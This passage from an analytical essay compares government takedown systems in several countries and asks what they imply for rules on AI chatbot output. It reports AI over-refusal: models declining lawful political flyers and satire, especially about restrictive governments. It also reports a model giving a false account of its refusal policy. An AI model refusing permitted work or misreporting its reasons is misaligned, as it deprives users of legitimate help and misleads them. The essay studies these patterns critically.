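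Vague categories, such as "communications ethics" in South Korea and public order in Turkey, make political removals easier, but precise categories can be political too. South Korea's National Security Act can be used against praise of North Korea. In May 2024, the intelligence service asked for blocks on 29 versions of "Friendly Father", a music video portraying Kim Jong-un as a kindly leader, which Freedom House reports had gone viral on TikTok. Turkey's ban on insulting Atatürk is also fairly specific, and India used its narrow security grounds to block a satirist's account.

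China is an exception in the other direction, because its rules are broad enough to forbid nearly any criticism of the government, yet censors in 2011 left most of it alone. Who controls an agency seems to matter at least as much as how its rules are worded. Before South Korea's 2024 elections, the commission that judged ruling party members' complaints about unfavourable reports had a majority from their own side.

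Authors can't appeal a removal they don't know about, so we would expect a low objection rate like Korea's, which is under one in ten thousand. In Turkey, İFÖD found that the regulator often did not send Article 8/A decisions to the publishers they concerned. A notice can also be too vague to help. The Wire's *Fresh Govt Takedown Orders on Facebook, X Target Mohammed Zubair, News Outlets* reports that after Meta blocked the page of the Indian outlet Molitics, the outlet learned only that the notice came from "The Government of India / Law Enforcement". That description could refer to any of a very large number of offices.

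However, people who are told about an order do not always appeal. Hosts received every order that French police sent under the EU regulation in 2024, and none of them appealed. Some publishers appeal repeatedly and get no answer. The Turkish news site Diken took 33 cases about blocked stories on President Erdoğan and his family to the Constitutional Court between 2015 and 2022. All 33 were still pending when its publisher went to the European Court of Human Rights.

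The last claim is that courts correct single orders more readily than whole systems. South Korea's record since 2002 fits this claim well. Choi won twice, but the power used against him survived. Open Net reports that the Supreme Court overturned orders by the election commission in December 2025. Top courts in India and France have also upheld the main blocking systems.

But constitutional courts struck down whole powers in South Korea in 2002, France in 2020 and Turkey in 2023, so the claim is too strong. The opposite is nearly true in Turkey, where the Constitutional Court annulled Article 9 but did not decide a single individual application about the blocking law in 2025. Two challenges connected with Article 8/A have also been pending at the European Court for more than six years. It is easier to predict what happens after a court strikes down a power. South Korea and France passed replacements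 that their courts accepted, and in Turkey other provisions partly replaced the annulled one.

### What the platforms' own reports add

Platforms publish their own counts of government demands, which can be used to check what agencies and their critics say. In the first half of 2024, X acted on 71% of the legal requests it received worldwide, up from 51% in 2021, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey ranks second globally in requests for content removal from X*. The rate was 73% for South Korea and 80% for the European Union. X later reported 91% for India. These legal systems have little in common, so the similar rates support the idea that companies comply mainly because a single post is not worth the effort of contesting a request. But X counts accounts and posts it withheld in one country together with accounts it acted against under its own terms, so the rate partly reflects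 X's own rules as well as its compliance with local law.

Companies sometimes refuse government demands to restrict content. After the arrest of Istanbul's mayor, Turkey fined Meta for refusing to restrict content that Meta thought was clearly in the public interest, according to ABC News' *Meta hit with fines by Turkey after refusing to restrict content*. In August 2026, Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security demanded that Meta restrict 100 pages and profiles linked to activists and political groups abroad. Meta's *Case studies* reports that the company temporarily restricted 23 and did not restrict the other 77, even though Vietnam could have blocked its services.

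Google's data is also useful because it includes the courts. Kieran Maynard, a main author of the Greater China part of Google's transparency report for a decade, finds in *Three Things Worth Noticing in the Google Removal Request Data* that France, Germany, India and Brazil dominate the requests that cite defamation, while a narrower group of countries accounts for a disproportionate share of those that cite criticism of the government. France's police orders rarely concern defamation, so the French column of the table omits many removals that go through judges. In South Korea, the commission handles much of that work itself, which explains part of the gap between the two countries.

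Google categorizes each request by the reason the requester gives, so a minister who calls a critical article defamatory adds to the defamation count. Besides binding demands, the totals include court orders that were not addressed to Google and requests to check content against Google's own rules. The removal rate in Maynard's *Government Requests to Remove Content from Google* also includes content that was already gone when Google checked.

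Meta's figures have the opposite problem, because they omit content removed for breaking the company's own rules. In August 2026, Saudi Arabia asked Meta to restrict 183 accounts, pages and profiles, including some that carried political satire and reporting on conflicts in the region. Meta removed 92 under its own rules and restricted 91 under Saudi law. By Meta's stated method, only those 91 belong in its published total. None of the Korean requests to Automattic would be counted under this method, because Automattic attributed every removal to its own policies.

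According to Meta's *How we assess reports of content violating local law*, the total also excludes advertisements and Marketplace posts. These presumably include many scams, so political material will look like a larger share of government demands than it is.

Governments sometimes press platforms to reduce the reach of posts without removing them. Vietnam demanded that Meta change Threads' algorithms so that fewer people would see posts about a 2025 traffic incident. Meta took the topics off the app's trending list in Vietnam but left the posts up, so the change would not appear in a count of blocked posts.

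The reports are least informative about the countries where the state has the most control. X is blocked in China, so its figures contain almost nothing about Chinese censorship. In Turkey, the blocking law requires companies to publish reports, but X's cover only applications by individuals, according to Maynard's *Türkiye — Law No. 5651 transparency reports*. Meta's also include demands from regulators and courts, so comparing the two companies' totals could wrongly suggest that Turkey targets mostly Meta.

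### How small the political share may be

*No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (The Korea Herald, October 2026) reported that more than 17,000 deepfake sex videos were awaiting review as of August. Few people outside South Korea will have heard about them, but the 37 blocked videos about President Yoon's late arrivals at work became a standard example in international accounts of Korean censorship.

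This sort of selection can distort the record enormously. Suppose that 1% of an agency's removals are political, and that reporters pick up one in ten of those but only one in ten thousand of the rest. Political cases then make up

(0.01 × 0.1) ÷ (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.91

of the cases anybody reads about. The reporting rates are invented, but they show how a record that is nine-tenths political could come from an agency that spends 99% of its time on other things.

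We can put rough limits on the share of South Korea's blocks that are political. Freedom House's account of early 2024 includes 67 clearly political items: the 37 videos, the satirical clip of Yoon and the 29 versions of "Friendly Father". That is 0.03% of the 220,403 blocks in 2023, which is certainly too low, since nobody publishes a list to search for others. In 2012, defamation and the catch-all heading on aiding crime made up 11.4% of the commission's items. If all of those were political and the proportion still held, there would be about 25,000 political items a year, which is surely too high because many were private quarrels. Even 1% would mean about 2,200 items a year, or six a day.

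That estimate covers only the standards commission. The election commission asked for the removal of over 86,000 posts before the presidential election of March 2022, about three-quarters of the number the standards commission handled in the first half of that year. Many of these removals may have been justified, since the posts included unauthorised opinion polls and alleged lies and slander about candidates, but all of them concerned an election. The political share of removals may therefore differ greatly between agencies in the same country.

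India's record is also hard to describe as mostly apolitical. More than half of Meta's restrictions there in late 2025 concerned AI-generated content about local politicians, although courts, not agencies, ordered them. In France, terrorism accounted for 7% of police orders in 2024, and the political share can hardly have been larger.

A small share of blocks can cause most of the harm. By İFÖD's count, Turkish judges blocked 985 X accounts with about 25.8 million followers in total within days of the Istanbul mayor's detention. The number of accounts was equal to only 0.4% of the number of domains Turkey blocked that year. But a student group blocked during a protest loses its audience when it most needs one, whereas a betting site can reopen at a new address the next day and lose little.

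Political mistakes are also harder to correct within government. No minister benefits when an agency wrongly blocks a shop, but if it wrongly blocks a story about a minister, the people who could make it reconsider may want the story to stay blocked, and voters who never see it can't object.

### Which safeguards changed outcomes

The strongest evidence comes from changes within one country. In Australia, eSafety almost stopped making informal requests about adult abuse after a tribunal treated one as a reviewable order, even though complaints arrived at a rate 46% higher than the year before and complaints that met the legal test at a rate 15% higher. The tribunal could decide the matter afresh, and its ruling covered a practice the agency used every week, so eSafety had to change its routine as well as withdraw one request. These figures do not show whether victims are better off.

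Turkey's annulment of Article 9 is the other large change, and it appears to have reduced blocks on news despite the use of other routes. Yet YouTube declared in 2025 that it was still removing content under Article 9, according to *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a study of platforms' transparency reports by the Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD). Removing a power works better if someone also checks that companies have stopped acting on it.

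France's outside overseer has fewer visible results, partly because the figures don't include early advice to the police. The first overseer got the Indymedia orders annulled, but only because parliament had defined terrorism narrowly. He would probably have lost if the law had banned posts that "disturb public order". Narrow categories probably help without an overseer too, although the lack of disputes over intimate images in Australia is only weak evidence of this.

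In Australia, a tribunal that heard from authors only after the removal has helped them more than a judge's approval has in Turkey, although a judge's approval sounds like the strongest protection in the table.

Publishing data has not by itself restrained agencies. South Korea's commission has long released totals by category, and the overall total kept growing. But without Australia's yearly counts, nobody outside eSafety would know that the number of its informal requests had fallen sharply.

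These records don't prove that a safeguard would work elsewhere. Five safeguards that can each be present or absent allow 32 combinations, and seven countries can cover at most seven of them. The safeguards also tend to come with independent courts, a free press and officials who expect to lose power at the next election, any of which might explain the results instead. Australia's regulator obeyed a tribunal, but Turkey's still withholds its blocking statistics despite a 2023 Constitutional Court ruling against this.

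The choice of countries adds another bias, because they have unusually well-documented disputes or new rules on AI. Japan sent X 46,648 requests in the first half of 2024, more than any other country. The South China Morning Post's *Twitter sees record number of government demands to remove content* reports that Japan also came first in an earlier six-month period, when five countries made 95% of the 43,387 demands Twitter received. Turkey, India and South Korea were among the five, so the comparison includes some of the countries that make the most demands. But a study that began with Japan might have found many requests and few scandals, or scandals whose coverage has not been translated.

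Notice to authors is the safeguard with the least evidence, but South Korea may soon provide some. Large platforms there must now tell authors when they act on a complaint, while corrective requests have traditionally gone only to the company. If authors don't object because they don't know about the action, objections should become much more common after complaints than after corrective requests, at least among authors willing to give their names.

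## What carries over from posts to AI models

South Korea's new duty to notify authors can apply only if there is an author. When a chatbot declines to write something, the text never exists, and usually only the user who asked for it knows. Output rules differ from removal orders in other ways too. Some differences suggest that the agencies' problems will recur in a worse form, while others make the agencies a poor guide.

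### From single items to every future answer

A removal order covers one item, or in India one item and its exact copies, while a rule on AI output covers every answer the model will give on a subject. Liu and colleagues point out that the effect of restrictions on a model therefore grows with the number of requests, and extends to private tasks such as drafting and translating, which platform moderators never touched.

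Even a low error rate can then produce a lot of errors. Suppose an agency makes 200,000 decisions a year, roughly the Korean commission's volume, and gets 5% of them wrong:

200,000 × 0.05 = 10,000 wrongful removals a year.

Now suppose a chatbot gets a million requests a day on subjects that a rule affects, and over-refuses 1% of them:

1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 wrongful refusals a day.

The chatbot's error rate is a fifth of the agency's, but it makes 365 times as many mistakes.

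These inputs are invented, although 1% isn't far-fetched. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models to repeat Wikipedia text about 421 social issues and found refusal rates between 1.2% and 3.9%.

A wrongful removal is usually worse than a wrongful refusal, because the post loses all its readers, whereas a refusal affects one user, who can rephrase the question or try another chatbot. If the average wrongly removed post would have had 365 more readers, the two systems would do about the same damage. But a model's mistakes cluster, since people who ask about the same subject tend to get the same refusal. This also makes them easier to fix, because a developer can correct thousands of refusals with one update, while the Korean commission would have to reconsider removed posts one at a time.

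We can therefore learn little about a rule on AI output from the volume of content the agencies handle. Their legal categories are more useful, because a phrase like "sound communications ethics" is just as vague when it applies to text that doesn't exist yet.

### Nobody to bring the case

Choi, Elston and Baumgarten went to court because they knew what they had lost, but a chatbot user usually can't tell why a request was refused and may not notice a slanted answer. Under *Murthy*, American plaintiffs already struggle to trace the removal of a post to an official's pressure. It would be even harder to show that such pressure kept a chatbot from producing an answer.

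The agencies' record probably gives too optimistic a picture of how often users will challenge an AI model's refusals. Few authors objected to removals, and we should expect even fewer users to challenge refusals.

Developers have more reason than platforms to object, and X left Grok's account up despite a Turkish court's blocking order. But X would lose very little by agreeing to change how Grok answers one question about a minister.

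### Restrictions that cross borders

When X blocked the Wakeley video in Australia, people in other countries could still watch it. A developer can likewise limit an output rule to one country by using a filter or system instructions, because these run on its own servers. Behavior learned in training is stored in the model's weights, so it is present wherever anyone runs a copy.

Liu and colleagues found a hint of this in two small downloadable models, one American and one Chinese. Together they refused 37% of political requests about China, compared with 22% of otherwise identical requests about foreign or invented places. The four commercial American models refused 23% of the requests about China and almost none of the others. The experiment could not separate the effect of the models' weights from the effect of anything the companies had added on their servers.

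The broadest test so far is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026. The Board reviews Meta's content decisions, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. Meta had no role in the study, and its model did not do well.

The Board tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It asked about ten jurisdictions, five of which actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey). The other five have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each place the prompts named four targets: a high office, a particular leader, an institution and the government as a whole. For each target, the Board made seven requests:

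- a flyer for a protest and a satirical poem, both critical of the target;
- three yes-or-no opinions, on whether the target was doing a good job and whether there were good reasons to support it or protest against it;
- a justification of violence against the target, and a satirical poem depicting violence.

The Board repeated each request five times, for 14,000 attempts, and received 13,524 responses after technical failures. It sent every request in English from Australia, mostly to American servers, and switched off the hosting companies' extra safety filters. It counted evasions, such as a satirical poem with no criticism in it, as refusals.

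On average, the models refused 14% of requests for critical flyers and poems about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% about the restrictive ones. The average hides very large differences:

| Model | Refused, permissive | Refused, restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
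| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The overall averages imply that the two remaining models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, refused roughly 45% and 66% between them. They would account for more than half of all refusals about the permissive jurisdictions.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a protest flyer every time it was asked for one against Donald Trump or King Charles III, and refused every time for Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand and the Saudi crown prince. Its refusal to write one about President Erdoğan included the false claim that its policy "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". The Board warns that a model's explanation of its refusal is not reliable evidence of why it refused.

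The legal setting made no significant difference to the other refusals. The models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both permissive and restrictive jurisdictions, and refused requests involving violence 94% of the time for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones. When they did give opinions, they were more likely to say that people should support the permissive governments, so they hadn't simply learned to favor restrictive ones. But they were also less likely to see good reasons to protest against the restrictive governments. Although the user was in Australia, the models mentioned risk in their reasoning in 57% of the answers advising against such protests, compared with 12% for the permissive governments. Much of the reluctance may therefore have come from concern for the user's safety.

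### What the Board's study can't establish

Every jurisdiction except Taiwan fell in the expected order. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate for critical material, above one of the restrictive countries, and the two Claude models refused most often. Of the 252 ways to place five restrictive countries among ten ranks, only two rank them this high or higher, so chance would produce such a result about 0.8% of the time. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but this calculation is only a rough guide because the Board chose the countries deliberately.

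Showing that the laws caused the refusals is much harder. The five restrictive countries also have less press freedom and treat protesters more harshly, and either could have influenced the models. The Taiwanese don't risk prison for mocking their president, so something else must have made the models cautious there. My best guess is the dispute with China, but the study did not test this. Local law also can't explain why one of Google's models refused 30% of the requests about restrictive countries and another refused none.

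Training data could plausibly make a model's answers more favourable to a government without anyone ordering it. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a 2026 study in *Nature* by Waight, Yang and colleagues, found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large public training collection matched text from media coordinated by the Chinese state. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. The researchers then gave an open model extra training on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, when asked in Chinese about Chinese politics, it gave answers more favourable to the government than those of the original model in nearly 80% of cases.

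The researchers also audited 37 countries and found that models' answers in the national language favoured the government more where the press was less free. They acknowledge in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* that none of their studies proves the claim alone. Tang (2026) reports in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that they found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. Their results also mostly concern languages other than English, which the Board used for its questions.

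The Board describes the refusals as extending "the long arm of restrictive governments" into free countries. That may be their effect, but the evidence doesn't show that any government sought it. The agencies' record is a weak precedent here, because a blocking order always comes from an official and normally applies only within that official's country.

### Singapore's correction directions

Unlike a removal order, a rule on AI output can prescribe what a model must say. The nearest precedent is Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 (POFMA), which lets ministers order corrections. A correction direction requires the author to add a notice that says a statement is false or links to the government's facts, but the original post can stay up. Ministers can also direct a platform to show the notice to everyone who saw the post, or direct platforms and news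 media to show it to their whole audience.

The POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026) lists 146 correction directions to authors, 39 to platforms about particular posts and five general ones, in 92 cases. That makes 190 corrections in almost seven years, fewer than the number of items South Korea's commission blocked on an average day in 2023. Ministers have never used their powers to order an author to stop making a statement or a platform to disable access to one. Eight orders have blocked or disabled access to sites and pages, which is allowed when, for example, an author disobeys a direction.

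A few critics have received a large share of the corrections. The news site The Online Citizen and its affiliated pages have received 25, according to Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI. The Star's *Opposition politician Kenneth Jeyaretnam issued Pofma order* (2025) reports that Jeyaretnam received his ninth in March 2025 for claiming that the ruling party uses its control over land to push up prices. Together, they received at least 34 of the 146 directions to authors, or 23%.

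The government says they keep publishing falsehoods. The Online Citizen challenged three of the government's directions in court and lost each time, according to MDDI (2026). In March 2026 the government also ordered it to print a correction in *The Straits Times*, a national newspaper, over an article about the appointment of the Attorney-General (Ministry of Law's *Issuance of Correction Direction* (2026)).

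Losing a court challenge in Singapore is weaker evidence that a post was false than it may seem, because the challenger bears the burden of proof. The Court of Appeal settled this in *The Online Citizen Pte Ltd v AG* (2021), after two lower-court rulings had disagreed. *Freedman*, by contrast, puts the burden on the censor. A direction can also stand if only one of several reasonable readings of a post is false, according to the Singapore Courts' *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA*. The Court of Appeal dismissed The Online Citizen's appeal over an article on prison hangings, and partly allowed the opposition Singapore Democratic Party's appeal over its claims on employment. The Attorney-General's Chambers' *AGC Media Statement On Court Of Appeal Judgment In POFMA Appeals* (2021) stresses that the courts, not ministers, have the final say on whether a statement is true.

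The Online Citizen argued that a correction notice forced it to defame itself. The judges replied that it could leave its article up and tell readers that it was challenging the direction. The site still uses this freedom. When it received another direction on March 26, 2026, it complied and published *Analytical Inference Is not a false statement of fact* (2026), which insists that the site's article had only drawn inferences from public records. Readers can compare the article, the government's correction and the reply.

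If a developer trained a model to give the government's version, the original statement would be missing, along with anyone to defend it, and users wouldn't know that a minister had been involved. The Singapore court's reason for finding that corrections don't restrict speech would then not apply. A rule could preserve Singapore's arrangement by having the chatbot display a labelled government note beside its own answer. Without such a note, Singapore's preference for corrections over removals is no reassurance about AI.

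### Do alignment methods serve censors?

Developers use alignment methods to make a model behave as they intend, for instance to make it refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that these methods work equally well for hiding historical facts or political opinions, so researchers who improve them are unintentionally building a "censor's toolkit".

Ball and Hackemann rank the methods by cost and depth. At one end is filtering the training data, which is expensive but changes what the model knows. At the other are system instructions and filters, which are cheap but superficial. They reserve the word "misuse" for cases that violate internationally recognised human rights or serve a few powerful people against users' interests. They want alignment research to continue, because badly aligned models have harmed people too.

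If they are right, governments that control developers should get subtler censorship as training methods improve. Alibaba's Qwen models fit this prediction, since their refusals fell while their answers moved closer to the official line. A word filter can block a question about Tiananmen Square, but modern training also lets a censor shape what a model writes, such as a fluent paragraph about a military parade.

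Some of the other evidence fits less well. Ball and Hackemann cite Western models that censor themselves in Chinese, but as they acknowledge, this is probably an unintended effect of the available text. A developer would need the methods they worry about to remove that slant. They also cite Grok, whose instructions Elon Musk's company changed to reflect his views. Grok praised Hitler after it was instructed to be more "politically incorrect", which suggests that its powerful owner had a rather clumsy way of controlling it. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast wrote every critical flyer and poem that the Oversight Board requested, so alignment doesn't inevitably make models timid about politics.

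Better alignment makes a censor more effective, but only if the censor has power over a developer. Turkey and South Korea suppressed a great deal of speech with ordinary blocking orders and letters requesting removal. Withholding alignment research would not have stopped them, and it would leave everyone else with less reliable models.

### The case for written rules

Supporters of output rules have some good replies. One is that anyone with access to a model can test a written rule repeatedly. Outsiders can't submit thousands of harmless posts to the Korean commission to see what it would remove, but they can easily put thousands of questions to a chatbot. Suppose they want to know whether a new rule has raised over-refusal from 1% to 2%. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, they need about

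(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300

questions for each version of the model. Dai and colleagues already have a public collection of 3,121 texts.

The monitoring system AI Watchman also supports a second reply, that companies already make these decisions without answering to the public. The system repeats its tests regularly and detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material related to Israel. Early the next month, GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who send abortion pills by mail. The timing doesn't prove that the bill influenced the change. But users had no published rule to consult and nowhere to appeal, and a law could provide both.

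This is a strong argument for making companies publish their rules, but a weaker one for letting governments write them, because a dissatisfied user can switch to another company's chatbot more easily than move to another country. The benefit also depends on the state publishing its own rules, which the American government has not done for its framework on releasing frontier models.

Supporters can also point to narrow bans, such as those on child abuse material and intimate images. The agencies' work in these areas has produced few known disputes, and a developer can apply such a ban without judging anyone's politics. But governments often widen the categories later. France added torture and drug sales to its list, and India's AI rules put "deceptive portrayals" alongside child abuse material.

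### Five predictions

The agencies' record suggests some outcomes that future audits and company reports could confirm or refute:

1. Officials tend to choose the route with the least procedure. When a major developer first publishes a full count of government requests about its model's answers, informal requests will therefore outnumber binding orders.
2. Vague categories make political removals easier, and companies have little reason to defend a single item. Image generators in India will refuse harmless satire of real politicians more often than the same scenes with invented ones, and the gap will widen if officials enforce the ban on deceptive portrayals. Bans on child abuse images will have no comparable effect on lawful requests.
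3. Officials can get around a count of removals by asking for something else, as Vietnam did when it asked Meta to reduce the reach of posts without deleting them. Under rules that require a political stance, open refusals will fall while answers repeating official positions become more common, as in the Qwen series. This should also happen with developers outside China.
4. Authors rarely challenge removals, and companies fight mainly when a whole product is at stake. Of the first ten court rulings on output rules in democracies, at most two will come from cases that an ordinary user brought alone.
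5. Platforms usually obey foreign orders by blocking a post in one country, because that is the cheapest way to comply. Developers will do the same where a filter is enough, so those restrictions will mostly stay local. Rules that require retraining will change answers abroad too.

The prediction about informal requests is the safest, since South Korea, India and Australia all followed that pattern until a court or tribunal intervened, if one ever did. The prediction about borders is the most doubtful, because developers may keep a separate version for each large market if training gets cheap enough.

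### Logs, notices and published tests

The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose government requests that affect their models' answers at every stage, from training to after release. Existing disclosures about posts offer useful precedents. Singapore announces its directions in dated press releases in the POFMA Office's public *Media Centre*. Australia's yearly counts include informal requests, whereas South Korea's totals by category don't show which post an official objected to or why.

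A good log would therefore list each request separately, with the office that made it, the legal basis if there was one, and what the company changed. Governments and companies should both keep one, because a request that appears in only one log would be an obvious one to investigate first. But no log can record a company's guess about what officials want. A log could list Senator Blackburn's published letter to Google about Gemma, but it couldn't show why Google withdrew consumer access to the model without being ordered to.

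The Board also wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer. A developer can do this fairly easily for a filter, because the software records which rule it applied, but not reliably for behaviour learned in training, because the developer may not know the cause. The notice must also come from the company's own software, because if the model writes it, users may get another confident account of a policy that doesn't exist.

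Published tests are the most promising of these remedies because they work even when nobody knows the cause. Testers can change only the country or the politician in a request, as Liu and colleagues did, without first agreeing on what a neutral answer would be. They need to measure how often a model refuses overall as well as the gap between versions of a request. In the Board's study, GPT-5.2 treated permissive and restrictive countries almost identically, but it refused nearly a quarter of the requests about each. As with American purchasing tests, the scoring method should be public and some of the questions should be secret.

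Test results are useful only if someone can act on them. When a restriction is a company's choice, users can switch to a competitor. For example, an Australian who wants a flyer about Saudi Arabia can use Grok instead of Claude. Switching doesn't help much when a national rule binds every chatbot in the country. In that situation, a body like the French overseer, with access to the requests and the right to go to court, could bring a case that individual users are unlikely to bring themselves.

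Open Net proposes banning governments from choosing what developers remove from training data. The ban would need an exception for material that is illegal to possess, such as child abuse images. It also wouldn't prevent the influence that Waight and colleagues measured, because Chinese state media had already supplied millions of the documents in that training collection and the state didn't have to remove anything.
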